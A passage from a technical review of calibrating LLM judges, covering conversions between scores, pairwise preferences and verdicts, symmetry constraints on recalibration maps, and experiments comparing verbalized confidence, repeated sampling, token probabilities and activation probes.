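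If the scores for X and Y were independent, the probability that X beats Y would be 0.75. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) assumes independence when it turns two separate score distributions into a "probability of superiority". The result correctly gives how often one random rater's score for X beats another random rater's score for Y. When a single rater reads both answers, independence is doubtful because strict raters tend to be strict with both.

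*Bounding Causal Effects for Ordinal Outcomes Under Positive Dependence* (Mandel and Rodan, 2026) shows that an independence value such as 0.75 is not a safe minimum even when scores rise together, although Lu and colleagues suggested using it as one. Suppose answer X and another answer each get a 2 from half the raters and a 4 from the other half, and every rater gives both answers the same score. No rater scores X higher, yet independence implies a 0.25 chance of that happening. This discrepancy comes from ties, but Mandel and Rodan also give a three-level example without such perfect agreement, in which the true chance is 0.14 and the independence value is 0.156. They found a condition that makes the independence value a lower bound, but they consider it too strong for many applications.

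A more dependable remedy is to have the same people rate both answers and keep each person's ratings paired. Even then, someone who gives both answers a 4 may prefer one of them, so a developer who needs preferences should collect some directly.

### From preferences to scores

The opposite conversion fails because a comparison contains no absolute standard. Adding the same constant to both Bradley–Terry strengths leaves their difference, and therefore the preference probability, unchanged. Suppose an answer of strength s is acceptable with probability σ(s). Two pairs of answers can then look identical to a pairwise judge:

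| Strengths of A and B | P(A preferred to B) | P(A acceptable) | P(B acceptable) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| −2 and −3 | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.05 |

A calibrated preference probability of 0.73 can't show whether either answer is good, because it depends only on the difference between the two answers' strengths. Adding the same constant to every strength leaves the probabilities unchanged, so software for fitting the model has to choose that constant arbitrarily. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) mentions two usual choices, making the strengths sum to zero or setting the first one to zero. If they sum to zero, the average strength is 0 whether the whole set of answers is excellent or dreadful.

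The rescue is an anchor on an absolute scale. Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, built one for search results. Their LLM judge first compares documents found for the same query, which gives each document a Bradley–Terry strength. It then answers five yes-or-no questions about each document, ranging from whether the topic is related to the query to whether the treatment is thorough. For a document of strength s, the model assumes

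P(document passes criterion c) = σ(γ_c (τ·s + α − β_c))

Here β_c is the criterion's difficulty, and γ_c determines how sharply it separates good documents from bad ones. Both are the same for every query. The judge's yes-or-no answers determine the shift α and the stretch τ separately for each query. The stretch matters because a judge can be more decisive on some queries than on others. On one set of benchmarks, τ ranged from 0.86 to 2.72, excluding the lowest and highest 5% of values.

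Converting raw strengths into pass probabilities gave an ECE of 0.371 against the judge's own yes-or-no answers, and the anchored model reduced this to 0.017. Agreement with people is the more important test. Across queries, the correlation between the documents' mean score and the mean grade from human annotators rose from 0.538 to 0.795. The order of documents within each query did not change, because α and τ only shift and stretch the strengths. Anchoring assumes that the criteria and the comparisons measure the same quality. Questions about relevance would be a poor anchor if readers chose documents for their style.

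### From confidence to the probability of "yes"

Consider a judge that is always 80% confident. It says "yes, the answer is correct" half the time and "no" half the time. Its yeses are right 90% of the time and its noes 70% of the time. Overall it is right on 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 80% of its verdicts, so its confidence is perfectly calibrated. Now convert each verdict into a probability that the answer is correct:

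| Verdict | Implied probability that the answer is correct | Share of answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| No | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Both probabilities are 0.1 too low, which gives an ECE of 0.1 instead of zero. The judge's average probability therefore implies that 50% of answers are correct, when 60% are.

Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, point out that confidence calibration averages over everything a classifier might predict, but a user knows which prediction it made. In their hypothetical example, a classifier makes either of two diagnoses with 60% confidence, but one is right 20% of the time and the other is always right. They also found a milder version in a real image classifier. For predictions with confidence between 0.5 and 0.6, overall accuracy roughly matched confidence, but accuracy was about 0.2 when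 the classifier predicted one class and 0.9 when it predicted another.

Their solution is to require calibration given both the prediction and the confidence. For a verdict, this means checking yeses and noes separately and, if necessary, fitting a separate map for each. Converting confidence in the verdict to a probability of "yes" is also safe if yeses and noes are equally accurate at every level of confidence. Converting the other way requires no assumption. If the probability of "yes" is calibrated, an 80% "yes" and an 80% "no" are each right 80% of the time, so verdicts given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time whatever the mix of yeses and noes.

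*Beyond Consensus* (2025) describes an "agreeableness bias", in which LLM judges recognize good outputs much more reliably than bad ones. For example, a judge might pass 95% of correct answers but also 60% of incorrect ones. If half of all answers are correct, its "yes" verdicts are right 61% of the time and its "no" verdicts 89%. If 80% of answers are correct, the "yes" verdicts are right 86% of the time and the "no" verdicts only 67%. A calibration map fitted separately for each verdict can therefore go wrong when the share of correct answers changes, even if the judge behaves as before.

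### Swapping the two answers

A pairwise preference has a constraint that a verdict lacks. Leaving ties aside, the probability that A beats B and the probability that B beats A must sum to 1. A recalibration map g therefore has to satisfy

g(1 − p) = 1 − g(p)

for every p, and in particular g(0.5) must be 0.5. Platt scaling, σ(a·z + b), generally breaks this rule. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) points out that it has the same parameters as a logistic regression with one input, so the fitting procedure is free to choose any intercept that suits the labels. Suppose it chooses a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0.4. For an evenly matched pair, z is 0 and the corrected probability that A beats B is σ(0.4) = 0.599. The corrected probability that B beats A is also 0.599, and the two sum to 1.197.

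The map can also give both answers a better than even chance of winning. If A has a 45% chance of beating B, the map raises this to 55%, and it raises B's chance of beating A from 55% to 65%. For the two chances to sum to 100%, B's must be 1 − σ(a·z + b), which equals σ(−a·z − b). The map instead gives σ(−a·z + b), which matches only when b = 0.

Correcting verdicts can require an intercept, because "correct" and "incorrect" are different outcomes and a judge may choose one of them too rarely, whereas "A" and "B" in a pairwise comparison are just names. A slope of 1.10 and an intercept of 0.675 would fully correct the judge above, whose yeses were right 90% of the time and whose noes were right 70% of the time.

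A developer can enforce the constraint by including every labelled pair twice, once as (A, B) and once as (B, A) with the label reversed. The best intercept on this data is zero. Duplicating the pairs this way also makes isotonic regression symmetric. Particle physicists have a similar problem when they estimate whether a particle is matter or antimatter, and *Inclusive Flavour Tagging Algorithm* (2017) uses a form of isotonic regression constrained to be symmetric around 0.5.

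Tests of calibration need both orders too, as *RewardUQ* (2026) explains. Suppose a dataset always puts the answer people preferred in first place. Among the pairs where a calibrated judge gives the first answer a 0.7 probability of being preferred, that answer is the preferred one in 100% of cases. Adding the reversed pairs brings that share down to 70%. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) randomizes the order instead, which removes the same artefact on average.

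An intercept does have a proper use in pairwise judging if it belongs to the position on the page. Judges often favour whichever answer they see first or second, and Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, model this by setting the logit of the probability that A wins to

s_A − s_B + b if A appears first, and s_A − s_B − b if A appears second

With equal strengths and b = 0.4, A wins 59.9% of the time when it comes first and 40.1% when it comes second, because the intercept b changes sign when the answers swap places. The two answers' probabilities sum to 1 in each order, and removing b leaves each at 0.5 in both orders.

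A simpler approach is to ask the judge in both orders and average the two probabilities for A. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026) do this in *Who can we trust?* before fitting a Bradley–Terry model. Averaging restores the symmetry but distorts the size of the preference. If A is stronger than B by 1 and the position bias b is also 1, A's probabilities in the two orders are 0.881 and 0.5. Their average is 0.690, while the probability without position bias would be 0.731. *OSCAR* (2026) calculates a related example in which a model that ignores position estimates a judge's sensitivity to quality at 0.528 when the true value is 1, and warns that averaging over both orders doesn't necessarily correct the error.

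Cai and colleagues add that the averaged probabilities generally no longer fit any single set of strengths. If B is also stronger than C by 1, its averaged probability of beating C is again 0.690. Under the Bradley–Terry model, A would then beat C with probability 0.833, but the actual average is 0.842. The gap is small but grows with the position bias.

### Temperature scaling and Bradley–Terry strengths

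Temperature scaling has no intercept, so it satisfies the constraint. Swapping the answers changes z to −z, and σ(−z/T) = 1 − σ(z/T). Temperature scaling also keeps the same winner, because dividing z by a positive T doesn't change its sign.

If the judge's probabilities fit a Bradley–Terry model exactly, z is s_A − s_B and

σ(z/T) = σ(s_A/T − s_B/T)

Temperature scaling therefore just divides every strength by T. If three answers have strengths 2, 1 and 0, the judge gives the first a 73% chance of beating the second and an 88% chance of beating the third. With T = 2, the strengths become 1, 0.5 and 0, and the probabilities fall to 62% and 73%. The ranking and the relative distances between the answers stay the same. Temperature scaling can therefore fix a judge that is uniformly too decisive, but not one that prefers the wrong answer.

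Maps for scores have a similar limit. Subasic and colleagues point out that a non-decreasing map can't reverse the order of two items. But it can give them the same score, as isotonic regression does when it merges levels, and a preference derived from the scores then becomes a tie.

Real judges are rarely so consistent, and experiments have even found cycles in their preferences. When a judge is inconsistent, temperature can affect the ranking. Suppose a judge gives A a 55% chance against B and 55% against C, but gives B a 95% chance against C. A is the favourite in both of its comparisons, but a Bradley–Terry model fitted to these probabilities ranks B first, because B's expected number of wins is 0.45 + 0.95 = 1.40 and A's is 1.10. With T = 0.1, which pushes every probability towards 0 or 1, A's total rises to 1.76 and B's falls to 1.12, so A comes first. Qian and colleagues describe counting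 only the winner of each comparison as the extreme case of a low temperature, and argue that this can be more robust when a judge's probabilities conflict.

Temperature also matters when a developer averages the probabilities from several judges, because raising a confident judge's temperature reduces its influence on the result. If one judge gives A a 90% chance and another gives it 30%, the average is 60% and A wins. Applying T = 3 to the first judge lowers its probability to 68%, which still favors A, but the average drops to 49% and B wins.

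### The case for one shared method

These failures all come from using a summary, such as a confidence or a pair of separate score distributions, to derive something it doesn't determine. A single method could still work if the judge reported a full probability distribution over the possible outcomes in every format: two for a verdict, five for a five-point score, and three for a preference with ties. Strictly proper scoring rules such as the logarithmic score apply to all of these distributions, so a developer could then use the same training objective and the same test for all three formats.

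*AGORA* (2026) comes close to this. It combines ratings from several judges with a model for ordered levels, and treats a pairwise choice as a rating with three levels, "B preferred", "tie" and "A preferred". With z = γ(s_A − s_B), where γ measures how well the judge discriminates,

P(A preferred) = σ(z − w) and P(B preferred) = σ(−z − w)

and the remaining probability goes to ties. This is in fact the Rao–Kupper model with ν = e^w. Without ties it reduces to a Bradley–Terry model with strengths multiplied by γ.

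*Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) trains a linear regression with the Brier score to predict from a judge's internal activations whether its verdict is right. The same procedure applies to both correctness and human preference, and on the correctness tasks it beat every alternative tested for all six judge models. But it predicts confidence in a verdict, so unequal accuracy on yeses and noes can still cause problems.

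The theoretical argument is stronger if the distribution is joint, meaning that it covers combinations of outcomes. For answers X and Y, a judge could report the probability of every pair of ratings that one person might give. Adding up the probabilities of the pairs in which X is rated higher gives the probability that X scores higher than Y. Adding up the pairs for each possible rating of X gives X's score distribution. If the joint distribution is calibrated, both results are too. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) proves the equivalent result for rankings, that a model calibrated on complete rankings is also calibrated on every pair of items.

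They also show that a model can be calibrated on pairs without being calibrated on full rankings. Suppose all six possible rankings of A, B and C are equally common. A model gives a probability of 1/3 each to the rankings A, B, C and C, B, A, and 1/12 to each of the other four. For every pair, it correctly gives each item a 0.5 probability of ranking above the other, but all six of its ranking probabilities are wrong, since each should be 1/6.

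Calibration of the entire distribution is hard to check because the number of possible outcomes grows quickly. Two answers rated on a five-point scale have 25 possible pairs of ratings, and ten answers have almost ten million combinations. Gupta and Ramdas consider this kind of calibration infeasible to achieve or verify with as few as four or five classes, because a researcher would need many cases with nearly the same list of probabilities. In practice, researchers check particular events or cut-offs, and the right ones depend on the format.

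A shared method also needs different things for each format:

| Format | Labels | Additional requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Whether each answer is correct | Calibration for yeses and noes separately |
| Ordinal score | Ratings from the intended population | A model or scoring rule that respects the order of the levels |
| Preference with ties | Choices, including ties, by people who saw both answers | Swapping the answers must swap their chances of winning and leave the chance of a tie unchanged |

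A proper scoring rule rewards predicting the true distribution of whatever labels are used, so it can't make up for labels of the wrong kind. It also doesn't guarantee symmetry when a model has few labels or the wrong form. *AGORA* is symmetric because its two thresholds are −w and w. An ordinary model for ordered levels, fitted to the same three outcomes, might put them at −0.2 and 0.6. It would then give one of two equally strong answers a 35% chance of winning and the other a 45% chance, depending only on which one the developer had called A.

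## Experiments on confidence in right-or-wrong verdicts

Judges were overconfident in most experiments that checked their verdicts against known answers. Results differ on whether verbalized confidence, repeated sampling or token probability works best, and the answer often depends on how the researchers measured performance.

### Grading students' answers

Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues compared all three sources of confidence on yes-or-no grading. They had seven open-weight models (4 billion to 120 billion parameters) judge whether a student's answer satisfied one item on a marking scheme. The answers came from three datasets: RiceChem (8,392 long chemistry answers), SciEntsBank (10,804 short science answers) and Beetle (3,559 short answers about electronics). Average accuracy was between 69% and 78%, depending on the dataset, method and model size.

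| Average over datasets | Verbalized confidence | Repeated sampling | Token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, all seven models | 0.166 | 0.229 | 0.235 |
| ECE, three small models | 0.197 | 0.240 | 0.226 |
| ECE, four large models | 0.142 | 0.221 | 0.242 |
| Brier score, all seven models | 0.223 | 0.241 | 0.244 |
| AUROC, all seven models | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

Verbalized confidence had the lowest ECE on every dataset for both small and large models, even though repeated sampling used five times as many calls. But its AUROC was 0.61, which is no better than that of token probability and not far above chance (0.5).

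Most of the confidences were near the top of the scale. With repeated sampling, all five samples agreed on 89.5% of items, four agreed on 6.1%, and three on 4.5%. Average confidence was therefore about 0.97, but accuracy was about 0.74, and this 0.23 gap accounts for nearly all of the ECE. With the other two methods, 86% of confidences were above 0.8 and fewer than 1% were below 0.2.

The formula used to convert the judges' 1–10 answers into probabilities, (c − 1)/9, is also questionable. It turns a 5 into 0.44, which on a yes-or-no question implies that the opposite verdict is more likely to be right. A 5 out of 10 more plausibly means that the judge is unsure, and dividing by 10 would give 0.5. The formula can't explain the main result, though. Compared with dividing by 10, it lowers an 8 by 0.02 and a 9 by 0.01. This slightly helps an overconfident method, but verbalized confidence led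 by more than 0.06.

Without recalibration, the models' verbalized confidence predicted errors no better than a single well-chosen number, as measured by Brier score. A judge that reported its overall accuracy, p, as its confidence in every verdict would have a Brier score of p(1 − p). The large models were right on 78.3% of SciEntsBank items, so this constant would score 0.170, while their verbalized confidence scored a worse 0.183. They also did worse than the constant on RiceChem (0.209 against 0.191) and Beetle (0.213 against 0.195). GPT-OSS-120B, the best-calibrated model with an average ECE of 0.100, roughly matched the constant.

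Stated confidence, unlike a constant value, can be used to choose which verdicts people review, but only a small share can skip review. If a school tolerated a 5% error rate, it could accept 11.5% of GPT-OSS-120B's SciEntsBank verdicts without review. The highest share for any model and dataset was 19.5%. When confidence came from repeated sampling, almost no verdicts qualified even at a 10% error rate, because about nine in ten shared the highest confidence and no threshold could separate them. These error rates were measured on the test data and may not hold for new answers.

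Larger models had better verbalized confidence than small models, but their token probabilities were worse calibrated on RiceChem and Beetle. This may be partly because the judges had to write their verdicts in JSON. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) found that token probabilities rise above 0.999 in such output. A judge's earlier reasoning has probably determined the verdict before the judge writes it.

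Qi and colleagues found that judges built on Qwen3.5 assigned higher token probabilities to wrong verdicts than to right ones, with AUROCs of 0.32 to 0.49. Their alternative method estimates confidence from the judge's written reasoning. It splits the evaluation into smaller checks, computes three signals, such as how well the checks agree with the final verdict, and combines them in a logistic regression. This method raised the AUROC to between 0.56 and 0.70 for the Qwen judges and reached 0.72 to 0.91 for GPT-4.1-mini.

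### Choosing the correct answer from a pair

In *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Tian and colleagues tested 14 models on 350 pairs of answers from JudgeBench. Each pair contains one correct answer and one with a subtle error, and the judge must pick the correct one.

| Judge | Accuracy | ECE, verbalized | ECE, ten samples | ECE, token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 77% | 0.118 | 0.130 | – |
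| DeepSeek-R1 | 77% | 0.121 | 0.072 | 0.068 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64% | 0.180 | 0.345 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 63% | 0.264 | 0.349 | 0.345 |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 0.393 | 0.471 | 0.451 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 20% | 0.742 | 0.689 | 0.646 |

The accuracy column is for the runs with verbalized confidence. GPT-4o was no more accurate than chance, and its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by 39 percentage points on average. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so these figures are a poor guide to the accuracy of current judges.

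Verbalized confidence had a lower ECE than repeated sampling for nine of the 14 models. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy was 64% under both methods, but its ECE almost doubled with sampling because the model tended to repeat its wrong choices. Sampling worked better for DeepSeek-R1 and two smaller models trained on its outputs. For DeepSeek-R1, taking the majority of ten samples also raised accuracy from 77% to 85%, which by itself narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy.

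The weakest results are hard to believe. Guessing would be right about half the time, but Mistral-Nemo was right on only 20% of pairs, GPT-4.1-nano on 27% and Llama-3.3-70B on 42%. A Llama judge of the same size scored 64% on JudgeBench in *Calibrating LLM Judges*. The scoring may have counted unreadable output as wrong, which would lower accuracy and inflate ECE. The prompt may also have hurt accuracy because it requests the choice and confidence before the explanation, so a model that doesn't reason separately beforehand must answer before working through the problem. The more accurate judges were overconfident too, so the finding of overconfidence doesn't depend on these cases.

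Tian and colleagues also propose a new metric, the TH-Score, because people mostly act on very high or very low confidences and ECE gives these no special weight. The TH-Score counts only verdicts with confidence above 90% or below 10%:

TH-Score = (e^(accuracy − 0.5) − 1) × percentage of verdicts in these ranges

Accuracy here is measured only on the verdicts in these ranges. If 60% of verdicts fall in them and 85% of those are right, the score is (e^0.35 − 1) × 60, or about 25.

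The TH-Score rewards a judge for having many accurate verdicts at extreme confidence levels, which is different from calibration. A judge that is right 80% of the time gets a TH-Score of 35 if it reports 95% confidence in every verdict. If it reports 80% instead, it is perfectly calibrated but scores zero, because none of its verdicts fall in the extreme ranges. The score is negative only when accuracy in those ranges is below 50%. The published figures are about half of what the formula gives, and two tables in the paper list the top score of 17.52 for different models.

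The paper's other proposal is an ensemble called LLM-as-a-Fuser. Several judges each give a choice, a confidence and an explanation. Another model, the fuser, reads the question, both answers and all of the judges' output, and writes a final choice with its own confidence. With Qwen3-235B as the fuser, accuracy was 86.3% and ECE was 0.064, compared with 77.4% and 0.118 for the same model judging alone. A simple majority vote among the judges had an accuracy of 80.0% and an ECE of 0.108.

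The result depends heavily on the fuser. Qwen3-235B overruled the majority correctly 34 times and wrongly 12 times. GPT-4o overruled it correctly six times and wrongly 112 times, which brought accuracy back down to 49.7%, and its ECE rose from 0.393 to 0.441. DeepSeek-R1 also did worse as a fuser than alone. Ten samples from DeepSeek-R1 already reached 85.4% accuracy and an ECE of 0.072. The best of twelve fusers judged only three more of the 350 pairs correctly, so the experiment gives little reason to prefer a fuser to repeated sampling from one strong judge.

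### Linear probes

The methods so far use a judge's text or token probabilities. The regression in *Calibrating LLM Judges* instead uses the judge's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. The regression is a linear probe, a weighted sum of these numbers.

First, the judge reads a question and two answers, reasons about them and gives its verdict. The prompt encourages it to mention any uncertainty while reasoning. The researchers then record the activations at the last token from a layer near the middle of the network. These form a long list of numbers, h. The label y is 1 if the judge chose the answer that the dataset marks as better, and 0 otherwise. The probe computes

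r = w·h + b

and training adjusts the weights w and the constant b to minimize the average of (r − y)², which is the Brier score. For a new judgement, the probe's output is the confidence, with values below 0 set to 0 and values above 1 set to 1. The judge itself doesn't change, and one run is enough.

The team trained each probe on 4,000 examples from Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a collection with two parts. PPE Correctness contains pairs of answers to problems in areas such as mathematics, coding and science. PPE Preference contains pairs that people compared on LM Arena, the site formerly called Chatbot Arena. Half of the training examples came from each part. The team then tested the probes on the remaining PPE data and on two benchmarks that they had not used for training, JudgeBench and RewardBench, which is mostly about chat and human preference. These are the ECEs for two of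 the eight judges:

| Test set | Judge | Verbalized confidence | Majority of ten samples | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Correctness | Llama 70B | 0.131 | 0.202 | 0.025 |
| | Qwen 32B | 0.108 | 0.137 | 0.028 |
| PPE Preference | Llama 70B | 0.121 | 0.223 | 0.047 |
| | Qwen 32B | 0.194 | 0.065 | 0.077 |
| JudgeBench | Llama 70B | 0.145 | 0.224 | 0.077 |
| | Qwen 32B | 0.107 | 0.198 | 0.059 |
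| RewardBench | Llama 70B | 0.045 | 0.041 | 0.067 |
| | Qwen 32B | 0.027 | 0.035 | 0.106 |

The other judges based on Llama and Qwen followed much the same pattern as the two in the table. Six of the eight judges were ordinary Llama and Qwen models or versions fine-tuned for judging. For all six, the probe had the lowest ECE on PPE Correctness and JudgeBench. On PPE Preference, it had the lowest ECE for the four Llama judges, but majority voting had a slightly lower ECE for the two Qwen judges, using ten times as much computation. On RewardBench, the probe never had the lowest ECE, and for five of the six judges it had the highest.

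The probes had an advantage in this comparison because they were trained on 4,000 labels, whereas the researchers used verbalized confidence and vote shares without recalibrating them. Platt scaling or isotonic regression on the same labels would probably have closed part of the gap.

The AUROC results support the same conclusion, because a recalibration map that only stretches or shifts confidence doesn't change AUROC. On JudgeBench, the probe's AUROC was 0.712 for Qwen 32B and 0.581 for Llama 70B, compared with 0.692 and 0.580 for verbalized confidence. The probes therefore brought confidence much closer to the judges' accuracy but were barely better at separating right verdicts from wrong ones. They are still useful to anyone who has the labels and access to the model's activations, since they require no extra calls.

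The PPE Preference results test confidence against recorded human choices rather than correctness, although the training procedure treats both kinds of label alike.

The procedure also reduces responses from three prompt styles to a single yes-or-no label. Llama judges named the better answer. Qwen judges scored each answer from 0 to 10, and the higher score counted as the choice. GPT-OSS-20B picked one of five options, from "A is significantly better" through a tie to "B is significantly better". The label records only whether the judge ranked the right answer higher. Scores of 9 and 3 produce the same label as scores of 7.1 and 7.0, so the experiment doesn't test whether the scores match human ratings. Because each model family had its own prompt style, nobody can tell whether Qwen's different results on PPE Preference come from the model or from the scoring prompt.

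### How measurement choices change the winner

For GPT-OSS-20B, whether the probe or majority voting is better calibrated depends on the metric. On PPE Correctness, the probe had a worse ECE than majority voting (0.119 against 0.103) but a better Kuiper statistic (0.069 against 0.099), which is the metric *Calibrating LLM Judges* mainly relies on. The same reversal happened on JudgeBench. To calculate the Kuiper statistic, the researchers sort verdicts by confidence and keep a running total of outcome minus confidence, giving more weight to confident verdicts. The statistic is the distance between the total's highest and lowest points.

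Another problem arises when a model gives many answers the same confidence, because users then have few thresholds to choose from when rejecting uncertain answers. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, studied tasks such as deciding whether a film review is positive. On the film review task, Qwen3-32B used only eight different confidence values and gave more than half of its answers a confidence of exactly 95%. Rejecting the least confident 23.6% of its predictions left the rest 97.9% accurate. The next available threshold rejected 39.7%, so a user who wanted 98% accuracy had to reject that many.

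Researchers often summarize this trade-off by plotting accuracy against the share of predictions rejected and measuring the area under the curve. The area depends on how they connect the points. Suppose 90% of predictions share the same top confidence and 75% of those are right. A user must accept or reject the whole group. By convention the curve ends at 100% accuracy when every prediction is rejected, so a straight line across the group rises from 75% to 100%, as though stricter thresholds within the group would raise accuracy. A stepwise curve stays at 75% until every prediction is rejected.

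| Source of confidence | Area with straight lines | Area with steps |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling, four calls | 0.808 | 0.683 |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.758 | 0.713 |
| Token probability | 0.723 | 0.723 |

These are averages for Qwen3-32B over four datasets. Repeated sampling dropped from first to last of the five methods that Merdjanovska and colleagues compared. Token probability's values are spread out enough that the choice made no difference to it. Steps are the better choice here because they count only thresholds that a user could apply.

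The same paper spreads out verbalized confidence by averaging over the digits that the model might have written, weighted by their token probabilities. Suppose the model writes "95", but the first digit had a 70% chance of being 9 and a 30% chance of being 8, while the second was certain to be 5. The confidence becomes 10 × 8.7 + 5 = 92. This method gave at least 630 different values per dataset, and a user could now reach 98% accuracy on film reviews by rejecting 28.1%. The stepwise area rose to 0.736, but the ECE only fell from 0.235 to 0.234, so finer thresholds don't by themselves correct overconfidence.

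The experiment also included random confidence numbers, which had an ECE of 0.223, slightly better than verbalized confidence. Their AUROC was 0.48, so they were no better than chance at finding errors. Ranking by ECE alone would still have put them above a signal with an AUROC of 0.66. Hsiao warns that ECE can also miss when confidences collapse onto a few values, and reports their spread too.

The prompt can also change which signal is better. When Kim and Kang changed only the text before an answer, the ranking of the signals reversed under AUROC as well as ECE, again in 8 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. The wording of the instructions mattered more than where the answer began. Changing the number of ECE bins did not change the count of reversals.

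The effect of the marking rule on the comparison between token probability and verbalized confidence depended on the prompt. When Kim and Kang required an exact match with a reference answer, accuracy fell by 0.106 on average. After a bare question, token probabilities had mostly been below accuracy and verbalized confidence above it, so the lower accuracy moved the ECE comparison by 0.181 in favor of token probability. After the prompt that had produced the answers, both signals were too high, and the stricter rule moved the comparison by only 0.005.

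Recalibration doesn't remove the dependence on the prompt. Applying a recalibration map fitted under one prompt to token probabilities from another raised the Brier score by 0.05 to 0.15 on average, compared with using a map fitted under the same prompt as the probabilities. A developer who rewords a judge's prompt should therefore refit the map.

In the part of the study closest to judging, models rated their confidence in an answer they were given. They were only 0.056 more confident in the standard reference answer than in a plausible wrong answer from another model. On trivia questions, switching between two correct wordings changed confidence by 0.114, about twice as much. Models that had answered a question wrongly were also 0.044 more confident in their own wrong answer than in another model's. Confidence in a supplied answer may therefore partly reflect familiar wording.

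These models were fairly small, mostly with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and prompt effects may be weaker for judges with a fixed set of verdicts. When the models chose a letter from listed options, the change in context shifted the ECE comparison by no more than 0.057 for four of the five models. For the fifth, Qwen3.5-9B, the shift was 0.148 on one dataset and 0.343 on the other. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) found more broadly that methods with good calibration or discrimination often fail when the prompt changes, or don't react when the answer's meaning changes.

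### Why high accuracy can hide overconfidence

Comparing confidence with labels shows how well one judge was calibrated with one prompt on one mix of items. A low ECE doesn't show that the judge can recognize difficult items. For example, a judge that always reports 95% confidence has an ECE of 0.01 on a benchmark where it is right 94% of the time, but 0.35 on harder items where it is right only 60% of the time.

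*Calibrating LLM Judges* tested J1 Llama 8B, a model fine-tuned for judging, on RewardBench and JudgeBench. On RewardBench, the model was right on 84.4% of pairs and its verbalized confidence had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.007. On JudgeBench, its accuracy was 54.9% and its ECE was 0.263. These figures imply that its average confidence was about 0.84 or 0.85 on RewardBench and, if it was overconfident throughout, still about 0.81 on JudgeBench, where its accuracy was almost 30 percentage points lower.

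The probe for the same judge was instead underconfident on RewardBench. Its ECE there was 0.190, which corresponds to an average confidence of roughly 0.65 if it was underconfident throughout. The probe's training examples came from PPE, where the judge was right on only about 60% of the items, and this apparently lowered the probe's confidence on the easier RewardBench items. The researchers see underconfidence as an advantage where false positives do serious harm, as in medicine or law. It also means that human reviewers would have to check many correct verdicts.

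Matta, Naphade and Zou point out in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* that calibration depends on the distribution of the test items. A developer would choose verbalized confidence after testing J1 Llama 8B only on RewardBench, but the probe after testing it only on JudgeBench. To find out which is better for a particular job, the developer needs to get labels for a sample of the items the judge will see and calculate ECE separately for the easy and hard ones.

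## Experiments that fit judge scores to human ratings

Unlike a right-or-wrong verdict, a score can be off by one level or by three. A judge can also rank answers correctly while scoring them all too high. Experiments on scores therefore measure how far the judge's scores are from human ratings and in which direction. Many then fit a correction on a labelled sample.

### How raw scores go wrong

In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) took 5,000 prompts, each with a better and a worse response, and had 12 open-weight judges score every response ten times. The scores bunched near the top. On a ten-point scale, judges such as Qwen2.5 70B gave even the worse responses an average between 7 and 8.

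Bunching produces ties. On a five-point scale, Llama 70B gave GPT-4's preferred response a higher score in 50.1% of pairs, an equal score in 42.5% and a lower score in 7.4%. A ten-point scale cut ties to 27.1% but increased lower scores for the preferred response to 11.7%.

The scores also changed from run to run. The most consistent judges gave their most common score for a response in only 70–80% of runs, and the least consistent did so in 40–50%.

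High scores don't prove that a judge is lenient, because the responses may have been good, and this test had no human ratings to compare with. In FLASK, another dataset in the same paper, people and GPT-4 rated the same 2,001 responses. GPT-4 was stricter, averaging 3.62 to the human raters' 3.81, and its scores were more spread out. Bunching and leniency are common, but they depend on the judge and the task.

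In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) tested 120 judges, one for each combination of ten models, three prompts and four scales. Each judge rated about 500 sentences for sentiment and about 500 for toxicity. Ten to fifteen people had rated each sentence from 1 to 7, and Vaugrante and Hagendorff converted every judge's scores to that scale.

The judges' averages differed from the human averages by only 0.11 points, so raw scores are not always far off. But changing only the scale could move a judge's average by up to 0.93 points. The main cause was a scale from −3 to 3, on which judges overrated toxicity by 0.31 points on average. The researchers suspect that models interpret 0 as "neutral" rather than as the middle of the scale. Among the other scales, the choice of scale shifted toxicity averages by only 0.07 points. Each model also tended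 to rate either too high or too low, and this tendency was consistent across the two tasks.

A small average difference can hide larger errors on individual items. For sentiment, the judges' averages were off by 0.07 points, but their scores for single sentences were off by 0.37. Errors on single items were smaller on the scales from 0 to 1 and from 0 to 100 than on the two seven-level scales (0.44 against 0.55 over both tasks). Rounding probably explains part of this. The human average for a sentence can be a fraction such as 4.4, and a judge limited to whole numbers will typically miss such averages by about 0.25 even if it always picks the nearest whole number.

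Rating the tone of a sentence is easier than rating the quality of an answer, so most judges may make larger errors than these. The results show that an offset is specific to a combination of model, prompt and scale, so a correction fitted for one combination may be wrong for another.

### The mean of the judge's score distribution

A judge usually reports its most likely score, which discards the probabilities it gave to the other scores. Suppose a judge gives two answers these probabilities:

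| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Most likely | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 4 | 4.3 |
| Answer B | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 4 | 3.6 |

The most likely scores are tied, but the means favor A.

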